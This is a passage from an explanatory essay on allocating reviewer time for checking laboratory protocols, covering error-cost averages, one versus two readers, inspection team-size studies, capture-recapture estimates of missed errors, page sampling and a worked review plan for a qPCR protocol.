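A laboratory can underestimate T, the average number of hours lost per missed error, if its records don't include rare but severe errors. Suppose that 99 of every 100 missed errors waste 10 hours of work, and one destroys patient samples that would take 2,000 hours to replace. The average is about 30 hours. But a laboratory that has recorded only 50 missed errors has a 61 percent chance of never having seen one that destroyed samples. In that case, it would estimate T at 10 hours, and its reviewers would read about 1.7 times too fast.

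An average speed also spreads the reading time evenly. By the same formula, though, a passage where a mistake would do 100 times as much harm should be read at a tenth of the speed. It makes more sense to slow down a lot for the few steps that could destroy a sample or injure somebody than to slow down a little everywhere.

Some harms can't sensibly be measured in labour hours. If a wrong concentration could injure the person at the bench, the laboratory should decide what chance of missing it is acceptable and allow as much review time as that requires. If the samples are irreplaceable, it can also run the protocol on spare cells first.

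### One reader for four hours or two for two

A laboratory with four hours to review the example protocol could give them all to one person or split them evenly between two. In the search model, reviewers find 63 percent of the errors either way. Two reviewers each find 39 percent in two hours, and because they search at random, the second reviewer's two hours add as much as two more hours from the first.

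The table shows what happens under other assumptions, all invented.

| Assumption | One reader, 4 hours | Two readers, 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| The basic search model | 63% | 63% |
| Tiredness makes a reader's last two hours worth only one | 53% | 63% |
| Each reader can recognise 70% of the errors, and both recognise the same ones | 44% | 44% |
| Each can recognise 70%, and together they can recognise all of them | 44% | 49% |
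| Each reader needs half an hour to learn the background before finding anything | 58% | 53% |
| Each reader searches systematically and never repeats himself | 100% | 75% |

Two reviewers sharing the time do better than one if a single reviewer would get tired or if the two know different things. Different knowledge helps only a little when each has two hours, because that is too short for either to find every error he could recognise. With 16 hours in total, one reviewer would find 69 percent of the errors and two would find 91 percent. One reviewer does better if the background takes long to learn or if he can keep track of what he has already checked. He also has more time to go back to earlier steps, for example from step 97 to step 14.

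For any number of readers, the usual formula is:

share found by at least one reader = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each reader finds 39 percent of the errors, independently of the others, three readers together find 78 percent and four find 86 percent.

Readers find fewer errors than the formula predicts because they tend to miss the same difficult ones. *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections* (Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues, 2000) describes an experiment with 27 graduate students in nine teams of three. A team found 35 percent of the defects on average, and all nine together found 78 percent, compared with the 98 percent the formula predicts.

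A second reader can still be worth having. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader of 99,013 mammograms detected 616 cancers, and a second reader who didn't know the first one's decisions found 82 more. The second reader also recalled another 612 women for tests, so most of these recalls were false alarms. Because the second reading was a full one, the study doesn't show whether two short readings are better than one long one.

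### Team size in working software

Porter and colleagues ran a randomised study of 88 inspections of new compiler code at Lucent over 18 months. For each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, they randomly chose one, two or four reviewers and one or two teams. With two teams, they also chose whether the author would correct the first team's findings before the second team started.

The researchers concluded that team size and the number of teams did not significantly change how many defects reviewers found per thousand lines. Two reviewers did as well as four, and two people in separate teams did as well as two in one team. The exception was a single reviewer with no second team, who did worse than a team of two or four. They dropped that arrangement after seven inspections because it seemed too risky for a real product.

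Porter and colleagues' study is good evidence against assuming that more reviewers always help, but it doesn't show how to divide a fixed number of hours, because larger teams spent more hours in total. A typical inspection also found only three or four defects, so chance had a large effect, and the researchers didn't know how many defects each piece of code had. Boodoo and colleagues simulated experiments comparing teams of two and four on a document with a known number of defects. With five teams of each size, an experiment would detect the real difference only 58 percent of the time. Porter and colleagues had more teams than that, but the code their teams inspected varied, which makes differences harder to detect.

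The reviewers rarely found the same defects, so four people should have found about twice as many as two, but they didn't. One possible reason is that meetings of four rejected more of the problems people had noted while reading, and some of those problems may have been real. A laboratory can avoid losing real problems this way by having the protocol's author answer every written query instead of letting a meeting vote on it.

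When two teams of two inspected the code in turn, with corrections made in between, the usual wait before the last meeting rose from 10 working days to 20, with no clear benefit. Only four inspections used that arrangement, but the result gives some reason to let both readers of a protocol work on the same version at once.

Boodoo and colleagues got a different answer on team size by counting costs. Sixteen professionals inspected an 18-page software design, and the researchers pooled the defect lists for every possible team. They assumed that the teams held no meetings and ignored the cost of correcting defects found in review. The best team size was three when dealing with a defect later cost twice as much as one person's average effort to find it, and eight when it cost five times as much. A larger team here also spends more hours reading, so the trade-off is much the same as McCann's,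 with more reading worthwhile when missed errors cost more.

### Estimating how many errors both readers missed

Two separate lists give the laboratory a rough estimate of how many errors remain. Suppose that two people each find six errors in the example protocol and four are on both lists. They have found eight different errors. The second reader found four of the first reader's six, or two thirds. If he also found two thirds of all the errors, his six are two thirds of nine:

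estimated total = 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9

The laboratory would conclude that one error was left when there are two.

The estimate is too low because some errors are easier to find than others. Suppose each of two readers has an 80 percent chance of finding each of five easy errors and a 40 percent chance of finding each of five hard ones. On average, each reader finds six errors, and both find the same four (3.2 easy and 0.8 hard), so the estimate is 36 ÷ 4, or 9, when there are ten. If each reader had a 60 percent chance of finding each error, they would share 3.6 on average, and the estimate would be 36 ÷ 3.6, or 10. The estimate also leaves out errors that neither reader can recognise, such as a missing control that neither has heard of.

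Chance also makes the estimate less reliable when there are so few errors. With three errors in common the estimate would be 12, and with five it would be just over 7. Briand and colleagues have good reason to advise against estimates from fewer than four readers. Porter and colleagues gave up on the method because their reviewers often found completely different defects.

A small overlap is still a useful warning. If two people each find six errors and share only one, the estimated total is 36, and the laboratory should have someone else read the protocol, even if the true number is much lower. A large overlap is much weaker evidence that the protocol is clean. Neither result means much if the readers looked for different things, because their lists would then hardly overlap even if few errors were left.

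### Breaks, reading order and checklists

The evidence for shorter sessions is weak. English mammogram readers showed no significant fall in cancers detected over runs of more than two hours, and Backmann and colleagues cite research in which uninterrupted reading reduced recalls without affecting the number of cancers detected. However, in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2012), seven readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break of over an hour than in the next ten. A rested reviewer might similarly question more steps, but we can't tell from recalls alone whether he would find more errors. Breaks have few drawbacks, so splitting a four-hour read into two sittings seems sensible anyway.

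Two reviewers can also start in different places with little extra effort, although reading in opposite orders made no measurable difference in the large English mammography trial.

Having two people review a document in opposite orders would probably make coverage more even. In Fregnan's experiment, people found the discount mistake 61 percent of the time when it was in the first file and 36 percent when it was in the last. At those rates, if two independent reviewers read in the same order, at least one would find the mistake 85 percent of the time at the start and 59 percent at the end, an average of 72 percent. If they read in opposite orders, at least one would find it 75 percent of the time at either end. The average rises by only three points, but the higher rate at the end helps if the dangerous steps come late.

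The second reader could start halfway through the protocol and then return to the beginning, since reading it backwards would make it hard to follow. He could also trace each stored sample from its use back to its preparation, which would lead him from the 50 µl in step 97 to the 20 µl in step 14.

Les Hatton found no benefit from checklists in 308 software inspections. That is a fairly large study, and it gives laboratories reason to doubt long, general lists with items such as "check all volumes". A short list of the controls a particular experiment needs might work better because it would give reviewers knowledge they lack. This is a guess, and Hatton's result is a reason to test it.

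### Software checks, planted errors and a limit on submissions

Software should check units and totals before anyone starts reading. In the example, a program could compare the 30 ml of water with the column's capacity, recalculate the dilution and track the amount left in each tube, which would reveal the conflict between steps 14 and 97. The arithmetic is reliable, but the program also has to treat "lysate" and "reserve" as the same tube, and a laboratory should test whether it does this correctly on the laboratory's own protocols.

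In the Lucent inspections, 60 percent of the points recorded at meetings concerned readability or coding standards, and 18 percent were defects that needed correction. Porter and colleagues suggest leaving more of the first kind to tools or standards. McCann expects automatic checks to reduce costs, since people no longer have to search for the defects a program finds. But the laboratory shouldn't cut reading time in proportion, because the remaining errors are probably harder to find. If software removes six of the ten errors, the best rate under the formula rises by 58 percent. If fast reading is also twice as harmful for the four that remain, the best rate rises by only 12 percent.

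Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so they are more useful for tracking changes in a reviewer's performance than for estimating how many real errors the reviewer misses. If the mix of planted errors stays the same, a fall in the share found is a warning. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 40 percent, a laboratory needs about 97 planted errors before the change and 97 after. At two per protocol, that is 49 protocols in each period. The laboratory also has to keep planted errors from reaching the bench, so it is safest to plant them only in a separate copy that nobody will run.

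Reviewers' available time is enough to justify limiting the number of protocols submitted for review, without any theory of attention. If careful review takes 10 hours per protocol and the group has 20 hours a week, it can review two protocols a week. A limit also makes the people who ask a language model for protocols choose the ones they want to run, which they can do better than the reviewers can. But a limit on the number of protocols could encourage them to combine several experiments into one long protocol, so the limit should probably be on pages.

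### Reading a few pages first

A reviewer can save time by reading a few pages slowly and returning the draft if those pages are bad. In the Modern Analyst article *Using Extreme Inspections to Significantly Improve Requirements Practice*, the consultant Rolf Götz describes a software project that did this with nearly 100 detailed descriptions of what a new system should do. Reviewers sampled about 3 percent of the pages and counted violations of written rules, such as the rule that a description be clear enough to test. The writers revised the material until it had no more than eight defects per page, and then a group read all of it.

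Götz reports that the number of defects per page fell from about 24 to 8, typically after two samples. The inspections themselves cost €3,800, compared with €20,500 for the full reviews. He also claims large savings, but these rest partly on educated guesses. The project is a good example of how to organise sampling, but it is fairly weak evidence of how much money sampling saves, because it had no comparison group and Götz ran the inspections himself.

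For the example protocol, a reviewer might read three random pages for 20 minutes each. If a terrible draft has two errors on every page, those three pages contain six, and he will almost certainly find enough to return the draft. This takes him one hour instead of four or more.

Finding no errors in a sample of pages doesn't show that the rest of the protocol has none. Suppose the protocol's ten errors were on ten different pages. A random sample of three pages would contain none of them 18 percent of the time. Since the reviewer finds only 86 percent of the errors on a page at this speed, he would find no errors in the sample 25 percent of the time. A dangerous error on one page has a 12.5 percent chance of being in the sample, and he can see the conflict between pages 3 and 20 only if the sample includes both, which happens about 1 percent of the time.

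Language models create another problem, because producing a new draft takes almost no effort. If every draft has ten errors and reviewers pass a quarter of the drafts, somebody who keeps asking for new ones will need four attempts on average to get one through, and it will be no better than the first. Götz studied human authors, who could learn from what the reviewers found. After a rejection, a laboratory should change the instructions or source material it gives the model, and keep count of the attempts.

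### A review plan for the example protocol

Assume that software catches the wrong unit, the wrong dilution and the conflict between steps 14 and 97, which leaves seven errors. In the search model, the eighth hour of reading finds 0.27 of an error on average and the ninth finds 0.21. Eight hours is therefore about right if a missed error costs a little over four hours of work on average. A real laboratory would have to estimate both the number of errors and their cost from earlier protocols. Here is how it might use the time:

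| Step | Reviewer-hours | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Software checks volumes, dilutions and the balance in each tube | 0 | The arithmetic, if the software identifies each tube correctly | Which checks to include |
| 2. One reader checks three random pages and returns the draft if he finds three or more errors | 1 | Sampling theory, with one uncontrolled case study | Three pages and three errors |
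| 3. A qPCR specialist reads all 24 pages, with a short list of required controls | 4 | Slower reading tends to find a larger share of errors | Ten minutes a page, two sittings and the list |
| 4. A specialist in RNA extraction separately reads all 24 pages, starting at page 13 | 4 | A second reader usually finds some errors the first missed | The choice of specialists and the starting page |
| 5. The author answers every query, and one reader checks each correction and the later steps it affects | 1 | Repairs to software often introduce new defects | One hour |

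The draft will almost certainly pass step 2, because with only seven errors in 24 pages, three pages will rarely contain three of them. The last step is needed because corrections can cause new problems. For instance, changing the reserve in step 14 from 20 µl to 50 µl leaves 30 µl less lysate for the extraction. McCann cites an estimate by the software researcher Capers Jones that about 8 percent of repairs to code are bad fixes.

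In the search model, the two full readings find about six of the seven remaining errors. If each reader can recognise only 70 percent of them, independently of the other reader, they find about five. In either case, one or two errors would reach the bench after ten hours of work, compared with about six after a single two-hour read without software.
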